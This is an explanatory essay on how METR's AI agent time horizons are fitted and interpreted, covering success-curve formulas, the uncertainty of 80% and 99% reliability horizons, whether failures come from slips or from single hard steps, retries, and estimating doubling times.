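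Item-response difficulty cannot replace human time as a measure of task length, because its zero and units are arbitrary. An evaluator can say that one task is harder than another, but not that it is twice as long, and a forecaster can't use the scale to predict when agents will do a month's work. Converting difficulty into human time requires timed tasks, and very few of those take longer than eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between difficulty and human time to stay linear for longer tasks. If difficulty rose slowly between week-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability could carry agents from one horizon to the other, but if it rose steeply, horizons could stall while ability kept improving.

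## Fitting a time horizon and reading it at higher reliability

Evaluators have to estimate a time horizon statistically, because an agent may fail one two-hour task and complete the next. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, had agents attempt tasks of many lengths and fitted a curve to the results.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the procedure. The agent attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and every run counts as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

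*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

A computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, those figures become 70% and 30%. The formula gives the S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so statisticians call it log-logistic.

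Some of METR's tasks are variants of one another. METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a larger family less weight, so that nine tasks from one family together count as much as three unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws families, tasks and runs at random many times and refits the curve each time.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model did so well on a few RE-Bench problems. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

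An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who can learn which tasks the agent always completes can get much better than 50% reliability by assigning it those.

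### Three curves and what they imply

Ord's constant hazard rate gives an exponential curve, in which the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds the shape parameter κ. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. Solving each formula for *t* converts a 50% horizon into the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

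- Log-logistic: *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β), which is *h* × 4^(−1/β) at 80% and *h* × 99^(−1/β) at 99%.
- Exponential: *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, which is 0.32*h* at 80% and 0.0145*h* at 99%.
- Weibull: *h* × (ln *p* / ln 0.5)^(1/κ), which is about 0.15*h* at 80% and 0.0009*h* at 99% when κ is 0.6.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, this gives:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
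| Exponential | 3 h 13 min | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 2 h 50 min | 5.4 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2 h 30 min | 6.1 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 1 h | 17 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and the 99% horizons by a factor of about thirty. On very short tasks, the chance of failure is nearly proportional to *t*^β under the log-logistic curve and to *t*^κ under the Weibull. Making failure ten times rarer therefore requires dividing task length by 10 if the exponent is 1, and by 46 if it is 0.6. Each extra nine of reliability repeats that division, so a modest difference in the exponent produces a very large difference in the horizons for near-certain success.

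### How well each curve fits

In 2025, Ord laid exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. By eye, they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest such curve, with one number to fit instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon about 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

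The curve fitted people less well. METR's testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%.

Hamilton made the statistical comparison Ord had asked for. He found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had longer typical lengths, but κ showed no clear relationship with capability. He warns that the data are limited and that errors in the two fitted numbers are correlated.

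These results changed Ord's mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, as he explained in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. An agent with κ below 1 does better than the half-life rule predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. However, a curve of success against task length can't show whether the agent's risk of failure really falls during a task.

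κ may be below 1 partly because random errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve. METR estimated how much these errors distort the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's Weibull horizons imply a κ of about 0.5 before the correction and 0.66 after it. METR calls the correction very uncertain, but these figures suggest that the errors explain only part of the gap.

The data barely distinguish the Weibull from the log-logistic. Hamilton compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and each curve scored better for seven models. When he fitted all the models together, the log-logistic scored slightly better. METR instead left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest, and the two curves did about equally well. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted better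 than either, which suggests that METR has too few tasks to estimate each model's slope separately. That would make 80% and 99% horizons less reliable, because the conversion depends on the slope.

Hamilton reports that the two curves give almost the same horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but that in the tail the Weibull's horizons are shorter by a factor of ten and then a hundred. Ord reports a twentyfold gap at 99%. The formulas alone don't produce gaps this large. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve that agrees with it at both 50% and 80% differ by a factor of only about two at 99%. For the gap at 99% to reach twenty while the 50% horizons agree, the 80% horizons would have to differ by a factor of about two. The choice of formula therefore probably matters less than the fitted slope, though we can't be confident about either from METR's data.

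### Why Claude's 80% horizons look so short

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test of these conversions. On TH1.0, METR's original task set, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

From a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the exponential curve predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 predicts 44 minutes. Matching the reported 27 minutes requires a κ of about 0.48, or a log-logistic β of about 0.58. Ord had expected Hamilton to find an unusually low κ for this model, closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap. But Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other models, and Ord says he is "pretty puzzled".

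METR's formula also gives an implausible result if we extend it to 99% reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons imply a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, and those of Opus 4.5 imply about 7 seconds. The newer model would then be less reliable on very short tasks, although its 50% horizon was nearly five times as long.

A more likely explanation is that a few failures on easy tasks have flattened the fitted curve. The fitting method penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much against a curve as a failure on a task predicted at 50%. If an agent unexpectedly fails some one-minute tasks, the fit therefore has a lower β, which raises the predicted chance of those failures. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length. For the strongest models it also crosses 50% at a longer one, because METR has no tasks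 over 30 hours on which failures would pull the curve back down.

METR checked how much this matters by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Extending the formula to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 19 seconds for the real results and 4 minutes for the altered ones.

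METR had made a similar error. Until March 2026, its software included a term that favoured small values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the term lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

The choice of curve matters too. METR published horizons for Opus 4.6 under several fits, after correcting for errors in the human times, along with the size of each correction. Undoing the corrections and extending each formula to 99% gives:

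| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, the model's own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| Log-logistic, one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 11 seconds |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds |

The first two columns vary by a factor of about 1.4, and the last by a factor of 16. METR included the cap because agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks. Under the capped curve, no task is short enough for the agent to complete it 99.9% of the time.

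A later pair of horizons suggests that the unusually wide gap was at least partly noise. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about 4 hours from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, the length above which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The ratio of the two could be as low as four, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with about ten for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If agents were getting better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, the ratio should have kept rising.

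An 80% horizon is also somewhat ambiguous, because it can refer to tasks of typical difficulty or to tasks picked at random. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at seven out of ten one-hour tasks, and never at the other three. It succeeds 90% of the time on a typical one-hour task but only 63% of the time on a random one. A comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by someone who refers to METR's method as "our method", compares the two definitions for what was probably Opus 4.5. The essay's statistical model gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The commenter says METR's method is closer to the random-task definition, but can't explain why the essay's random-task figure is so low.

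An employer who gives an agent whatever work arrives needs the random-task figure. If she can recognise the unusually hard tasks and keeps them for her staff, she can expect something closer to the typical figure.

### Why the 99% horizon is nearly unknown

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time.

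An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that an agent is at least 99% reliable needs about 300 tasks of similar length and no failures, because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tasks. METR has about 230 in total, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because an agent tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his curve from METR's on very easy tasks, where failures might occur once in 10,000 attempts, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

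The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If one task in a hundred had a scoring error that rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score 99%, and an agent that made any real mistakes would have no measurable 99% horizon. At 50% success, the same scoring error would lower the score by only half a percentage point.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Newsroom America describes. These help to locate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, but they are unlikely to help estimate a 99% horizon, which depends on large numbers of short tasks.

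Without such tests, people have to extrapolate, and the human results show that this can be badly wrong. With Hamilton's human κ of 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than half a second. Yet METR cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks only once in 100 to 200 attempts. The human κ may describe how success falls between one-hour and ten-hour tasks, but it clearly doesn't describe tasks that take a few seconds. We have no particular reason to trust the same extrapolation for AI agents.

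Suppose a company wants an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours to issue 200 refunds a day with nobody checking them, and each refund takes a clerk three minutes. The exponential curve predicts less than one failed refund a day, a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 predicts about six, and a log-logistic curve with β at 0.6 predicts eight. Because these predictions differ so much, the company would do better to test the agent on a few thousand old refunds than to estimate its failure rate from its published horizon.

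Forecasts of when agents will be reliable enough for such work have the same weakness. Ord calculated in 2025 that, with a constant hazard rate and horizons doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would reach it about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability would add another two years. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about six years behind, and each further nine would add more than three years. Both calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. METR thinks higher-reliability horizons probably follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but it has no measurements to confirm this. Ord now describes the 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain".

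### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

When METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, many people concluded that AI had exceeded the range of the chart. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%, and that METR's existing tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. He adds that nobody knows whether progress will continue at 95% or 99%, because nobody has data at those levels.

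METR uses 50% because it is the easiest success rate to measure well. The curve is steepest there, so an error in the measured success rate moves the horizon relatively little. With β at 0.6, an error of 5 percentage points around 50% changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4, while an error of half a percentage point around 99% changes it by a factor of two to three.

This defence is strongest for agents whose 50% horizon falls in the middle of METR's range of task lengths, and it weakens as agents approach the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is still 13 times the lower end. Lee quotes Rein stressing that METR meant "extremely noisy" seriously. The 80% horizon of such a model is about an hour, well within the range of METR's tasks. Marcus is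 therefore right that the 80% horizon leaves more room to track the newest models, though METR found that reasonable changes to the curve can still double a recent model's 80% horizon.

Whether 50% is a useful standard depends on what happens to the failures. A commenter on Marcus's essay points out that the same agent can be extremely useful to a developer who reviews its work and a disaster for a business that sends the work straight to customers. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person redoes the failures, the average task takes 80 minutes of her time, which saves her a third. If checking takes an hour, she saves nothing. If she can't tell a good result from a bad one, a 50% success rate is worth very little, even with a longer horizon.

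People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, which suggests an opposite complaint about METR's chart. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong essay, argues that holding the success rate fixed at every task length probably makes METR's trends understate progress towards human-level performance. An agent that fails half of all month-long projects might already match the people who would otherwise attempt them. This is a fair point about comparing agents with people, but it depends on good measurements of how often people fail. The essay acknowledges that METR needs better ones, and that its horizon estimates are quite sensitive to them.

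## Deciding whether many steps or one hard step causes failure

Fitted curves describe how quickly an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but they don't explain why it falls. A longer task gives the agent more chances to slip on steps it can normally do, and is also more likely to include a step it can't do at all. The difference matters to an employer deciding whether to rerun an agent that has failed a ten-hour task. Another run may well succeed if the agent slipped, but every further run will fail if part of the task is beyond its abilities.

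### Two explanations of the same curve

The length formula comes from the step-counting model, in which an agent that gets each of *n* subtasks right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*^*n*.

In the weakest-link model, the agent never slips. Each subtask has a difficulty drawn at random from a distribution *F*, where *F*(*x*) is the share of subtasks whose difficulty is *x* or less. An agent with ability θ completes every subtask up to difficulty θ and fails every harder one, so it completes a task only if it can do the hardest subtask. All *n* difficulties must then be θ or less, and the share of tasks the agent completes is:

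*F*(θ)^*n*

This is the step-counting formula with *F*(θ) in place of *p*. If 1% of subtasks are beyond an agent's ability, it completes half of all 69-subtask tasks, the same share as an agent that fails at random on 1% of subtasks. In the weakest-link model, however, only the choice of subtasks is random, so an agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, whereas in the step-counting model its result can vary between attempts.

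People who explain the curve by multiplying probabilities often don't say which model they mean. Ord suggested that long tasks involve larger sets of subtasks "where failing any one fails the task", which is true in both models. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, writes the chance of success as the product of the chances of doing each step well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough. That product is valid for any sequence of steps, and the weakest-link model is the case where every chance in it is 0 or 1.

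On AXRP, Rein described a METR task that seems to depend more on one hard step than on many steps. It uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and the agent has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Researchers have published attacks on the original algorithm, but the agent must know which ones apply and understand the algorithm well enough to adapt one to the modified version. Rein called the task more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy". Making fewer mistakes in its commands won't help an agent much if it can't work out how to adapt an attack.

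A commenter in *George Adams's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, also takes the weakest-link view, that most failures come from particular tasks the agent can't do. The commenter considers testing whether GPT-5.1 could do 40 one-minute tasks 25 times each without a failure, and thinks it probably could, because none of those tasks happens to be one it fails at. On this view, repeating tasks the agent can do reveals almost nothing about its reliability.

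### Why repeated runs can separate them

Suppose an agent completes half of a set of 100 tasks, each with ten subtasks. In the step-counting model, it gets each subtask right 93.3% of the time, since 0.933^10 is about 0.5. In the weakest-link model, 93.3% of all subtasks are within its ability. An evaluator who runs each task once should see about 50 successes under either model. Adding tasks of other lengths wouldn't help her tell the models apart, because both predict 71% success on tasks with five subtasks and 25% on tasks with twenty.

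A second run of each task gives very different results:

| | Succeeds twice | Succeeds once | Fails twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-counting model | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 25 tasks |
| Weakest-link model | 50 tasks | 0 tasks | 50 tasks |

The models also differ on Ord's example of an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of two days' work. Both predict a 25% chance of success on a random pair of days. If the agent has already completed each half of the pair once, the step-counting model still predicts a 25% chance for the next attempt at the whole, whereas the weakest-link model predicts certain success.

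An agent may fail a subtask repeatedly even though it is capable of completing it. If it has a 5% chance of finding the crucial idea, it will fail six runs in a row about 74% of the time, so six failures aren't enough to tell whether success is unlikely or impossible. If the instructions are ambiguous, the agent may misread them the same way in every run, even though it could easily do what the client meant. A faulty scoring program could also mark every run as a failure. Repeated runs show which failures persist, but an evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out why.

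### How often an agent's runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans.

This rules out the simplest step-counting model, in which all tasks of the same length are equally hard for a given agent. It also rules out a pure weakest-link model, in which the runs in each set would all succeed or all fail. But it doesn't show why longer tasks fail more often. Suppose a third of tasks at every length were impossible for the agent because they needed a tool it lacked, and slips caused all its other failures. Its runs would agree much more often than Nguyen and Fithian's 60%, yet slips alone would cause the decline in success with length.

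Princeton researchers compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all of them do. These would be equal under a pure weakest-link model, but the researchers found a substantial gap for every AI model they tested. They concluded that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. From run to run, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. This variation creates many opportunities for slips, although some of the differences in order may have been harmless.

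A single scale of ability and difficulty also seems too simple. If it were exact, every stronger agent could do any task that a weaker agent could. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, but they still had to allow for more agreement between one agent's runs on the same task than ability and difficulty explain. Ududec's model also left unexplained correlations in success within groups of tasks, and he doesn't know whether they come from the selection of tasks or from a fault in the model. The tasks in a group may share a hard part that some agents can do and others can't.

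METR hasn't settled the question either. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR says it has not yet thoroughly explored models that let a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes humans. It thinks these models are fairly unlikely to move the horizons outside their existing confidence intervals, which is plausible because both explanations give the same curve for single runs. The choice between the two explanations matters mainly for what an employer or developer should do about the failures.

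### What two successes reveal about the hazard rate

Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) uses repeated runs to study how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord had concluded from Weibull fits that this risk falls as the agent progresses, but single-run curves can't show whether it does.

In Zhao's model, the chance of completing a given task that takes a person time *t* is:

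*p* = exp(−*Z* × (*t*/*b*)^*k*)

Here *Z* is how hazardous that task is for the agent, and it can vary between tasks in any way. The typical length is *b*. The shape *k* describes how the hazard rate changes within a task. The rate falls as the agent progresses if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1.

A single-run curve averages over all values of *Z*, and mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard rate on a varied set of tasks, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which looks like a steep decline. A METR log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any Weibull shape *k* of at least β, so a slope of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises.

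Two runs of each task provide the missing information. If the runs are independent once we fix the task, the chance that both succeed is:

*p*² = exp(−2*Z* × (*t*/*b*)^*k*) = exp(−*Z* × (2^(1/*k*) × *t*/*b*)^*k*)

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This holds for every value of *Z*, so it also holds for the average. The curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted toward shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/*k*), or 1/*k* doublings. With a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, however much the tasks vary.

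For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, the possibilities look like this:

| Shape within a task | Chance of two successes on a two-hour task | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls (*k* = 0.8) | 33% | 50 minutes |
| Hazard is constant (*k* = 1) | 36% | 1 hour |
| Hazard rises (*k* = 2) | 43% | 1 h 25 min |
| Agent always or never solves a task | 50% | 2 hours |

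All four rows have the same single-run curve. In the last row, the weakest-link case, a second run adds no new chance of failure, so the two curves coincide.

This approach separates length-related failures from the fixed share of impossible tasks in the earlier example. If a third of tasks are impossible at every length, they lower both curves equally. The curves are still one doubling apart if slips cause the other failures at a constant rate. The distance shrinks if impossible parts become more common as tasks get longer.

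### Zhao's results

Zhao applied this to METR's public data, which contain about 42,000 runs on TH1.0 and 24,000 on TH1.1. The results gave no good evidence that agents' hazard rates fall during a task. In the formal comparisons, no model had a 95% confidence interval for 1/*k* entirely above 1.

For the strongest models, the results pointed the other way. Four models with horizons of at least 100 minutes appear in both sets:

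| Model | 1/*k*, TH1.0 | Factor between the curves | 1/*k*, TH1.1 | Factor between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.52 | 1.4 |

A constant hazard rate would give a factor of 2, and tasks that agents always or never solve would give a factor of 1. In Zhao's main analysis, the confidence interval for 1/*k* lay entirely below 1 for all five leading models on TH1.0 and for nine of the ten on TH1.1. The two sets share 155 tasks, so the TH1.1 result is not independent confirmation.

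The TH1.1 result weakens when tasks with measured human times are analysed separately from tasks with estimated ones. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1. The same was true of the six models that Zhao could test on tasks with estimated times alone. Across all the TH1.1 models, not just the leading ones, the median 1/*k* was 0.66 in the main analysis, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones. Mixing the two kinds of task might have produced part of the main result. Smaller samples also widen the intervals, but that wouldn't explain why the medians rose.

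Runs might also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If an evaluator launches several runs together and the server has a fault, they may all fail. Such agreement would bring the two curves closer and make *k* look too large. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs that started in different batches. All five intervals on TH1.0 stayed below 1. On TH1.1, only five leading models had enough such pairs, and three of their intervals were below 1. This check can't detect a cause that affects every batch, such as a permanently broken tool.

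The results also assume that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun based on how hard they were for their length, that the single-run curve is log-logistic, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Nobody can verify these assumptions from these data. Ordinary random errors in the human times would move the two curves apart, so correcting for them would strengthen the results for the leading models.

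The algebra of the two-run shift is easy to check by hand, which is useful because AI assistants did much of the paper's mathematics and wrote its code. However, Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

### Rising risk or harder parts?

A value of *k* above 1 could mean that the agent becomes more error-prone as it works, for example because earlier mistakes lead to later ones. It could also mean that longer tasks are more likely to contain a part that the agent can't do. The second explanation breaks Zhao's assumption that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, but it brings the two curves closer together in the same way. Zhao accepts that METR's data are consistent with both a rising hazard rate and tasks whose difficulty for the agent grows faster than their human time.

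Calling *k* a within-task hazard rate assumes that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR has no data on this because it never observes one task at several lengths. Zhao proposes cutting a long task into nested versions, such as its first hour, its first two hours and the whole task, and running each several times. If an agent passes the first hour and fails the second in every run, the second hour contains something it can't do. If it fails at different points in different runs, slips are the more likely cause.

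Experiments that repeat one kind of step can't show whether agents fail METR's tasks because of the many steps or because of one hard step, since these experiments deliberately make every step equally hard.

### How much of the failure comes from slips

Comparing single runs with sets of four gives a rough answer. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is shorter than the single-run horizon by an average factor of 2.33 on TH1.0 and 2.39 on TH1.1. The factor would be 1 if the agent always or never solved each task, and 4 if it slipped at a constant rate independently in each run, because four one-hour runs give as many chances to slip as one four-hour run.

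Suppose both causes operate at constant rates. At each subtask there is a small chance *a* that it is beyond the agent and a small chance *s* that the agent slips. Four runs face the same hard subtasks but have four separate chances to slip, so the factor is:

(*a* + 4*s*) / (*a* + *s*)

A factor of 2.33 to 2.39 then means that slips account for 44–46% of the total risk, and subtasks beyond the agent account for the rest. The same calculation on Zhao's two-run results puts the share from slips at 31% for the typical leading model on TH1.0 and 43% on TH1.1, but at 58% for the typical model of any strength on TH1.1. These figures are crude because the calculation assumes an exponential curve, which doesn't fit METR's data very well, and counts any persistent failure as a subtask the agent can't do. Still, both causes seem large enough to matter.

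This limits how far better reliability alone can lengthen tasks. If slips make up 45% of the risk, halving them lengthens the 50% horizon by 29%, instead of doubling it. Eliminating them multiplies it by only 1.8. Any further growth has to come from agents learning to do subtasks they can't do now.

### Retries

If a client can recognise a successful result, she can run the agent several times and keep the first success. The benefit depends heavily on the cause of failure. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks:

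| | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only, equally likely on every task | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5's pattern | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Hard subtasks only | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With GPT-5's pattern, retrying cannot raise success above two-thirds. Most of the gain comes from the first few retries, so a client whose agent has failed four times should usually give the task to a person or a stronger agent.

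Retries can also mislead a developer who is choosing what to improve. An agent that succeeds in one run out of four probably has the ability it needs, and better checking or voting may make it reliable. If it fails all four, the developer can learn more from whether the runs stopped at the same point. If they did, she can give the agent the answer to that step and see whether it completes the rest.

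### Dividing the task

Dividing a task into parts helps in both models, but for different reasons. In the step-counting model, the agent that completes half of all ten-subtask tasks would complete about 96% of them if someone checked each subtask and reran it once if it failed. Rerunning the whole task once after a failure would raise success only to 75%. Checking each subtask works better because the agent doesn't have to redo the subtasks that succeeded when another one fails.

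In the weakest-link model, rerunning a failed subtask doesn't help, but dividing the task shows which subtasks the agent can't do. Failed tasks contain an average of 1.3 of these. If a person does them, the agent can do the rest. Across all tasks, including those the agent can finish alone, the person does about 7% of the subtasks, and every task gets finished. An employer could therefore get most of the labour saving from an agent that fails half its tasks when working alone.

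This depends on being able to separate the parts and spot the failures with little effort. That is realistic for a batch of data files that each have their own test. In a research project, the main difficulty may be deciding what the parts should be. Someone who doesn't already know how to attack the modified MD5 algorithm may be unable to divide that problem into easier ones.

### How the hardest subtasks shape growth

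The weakest-link model also changes the question of whether returns accelerate. The task length an agent completes half the time is approximately:

*n* ≈ ln 2 / (1 − *F*(θ))

The share of subtasks beyond the agent, 1 − *F*(θ), takes the place of the error rate. How task length grows therefore depends on how quickly this share shrinks as ability rises, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution. There are three main cases:

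- With an exponential tail, each equal gain in ability removes the same proportion of the subtasks that are still too hard, so it multiplies task length by the same factor.
- With a bounded tail, there is a hardest possible subtask. Once the agent can do it, hard subtasks no longer limit task length at all.
- With a heavy tail, very hard subtasks are rare but never run out. Each equal gain in ability removes a smaller proportion of them than the one before, so growth slows.

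In the following example, 1% of subtasks are too hard for the agent at first, and the first gain in ability reduces that to 0.25% in every case:

| Equal gains in ability | Bounded tail | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 subtasks | 69 subtasks | 69 subtasks |
| 1 | 277 | 277 | 277 |
| 2 | unlimited | 1,109 | 624 |
| 3 | unlimited | 4,436 | 1,109 |

After one gain, no one could tell from the agent's results which column it was in. By the third gain, tasks in the exponential case are four times as long as in the heavy-tailed case.

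If each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal gain in ability, the columns also show the returns to compute. Returns accelerate with a bounded tail, stay constant with an exponential tail and diminish with a heavy tail. A bounded tail could therefore produce the accelerating returns that a steady reduction in slips cannot. But if each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain in ability than the last, growth would slow even with an exponential tail. Lewis's objection applies here too. Ability has no natural unit, so we can only test the combined effect of the tail and of how ability responds to compute, which is how quickly the share of impossible subtasks falls as compute rises.

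Slips would also keep task length finite. If the agent in the bounded column slipped on 0.1% of the subtasks it could do, its task lengths would be 63, 198, 693 and 693 subtasks. The second gain would be slightly larger proportionally than the first, and task length would then stop growing until the developer reduced the slips.

METR's data offer weak evidence about the tail of the distribution of subtask difficulty. In the weakest-link model, a task is as difficult as its hardest subtask. With an exponential tail, the expected difficulty of the hardest subtask rises by about the same amount each time the number of subtasks doubles. If human time is proportional to the number of subtasks, task difficulty should then rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found roughly this pattern, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty was flat. With a bounded tail,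 the line would level off among the longest tasks, and with a heavy tail it would get steeper.

The step-counting model also predicts a nearly straight line, so we can't tell from this evidence which model is right. The evidence also covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours. A month-long project might contain difficulties that never appear in a day's work, such as choosing a new research direction after the original idea fails.

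The tail of difficult steps probably differs between kinds of work. An accounts department may receive thousands of invoices but only a few dozen kinds, so an agent that can handle the hardest kind will fail only through slips, however many invoices it processes. A research project can require an idea that nobody has had before, and there's no obvious limit to how hard such ideas are to find. Rapid growth in the length of routine tasks that agents can complete would therefore be weak evidence that research tasks will see similar growth.

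## Estimating the doubling time and testing for a speed-up

A fitted success curve gives the horizon of one agent. To measure growth, METR plots the horizons of many agents against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the release date in months, and *b* is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/*b* months, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12*b*) each year.

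Four of METR's horizons, as rounded by Lee, are enough for a worked example. The last column shows where each model would be if it lay exactly on the fitted line.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Horizon on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 8 hours |

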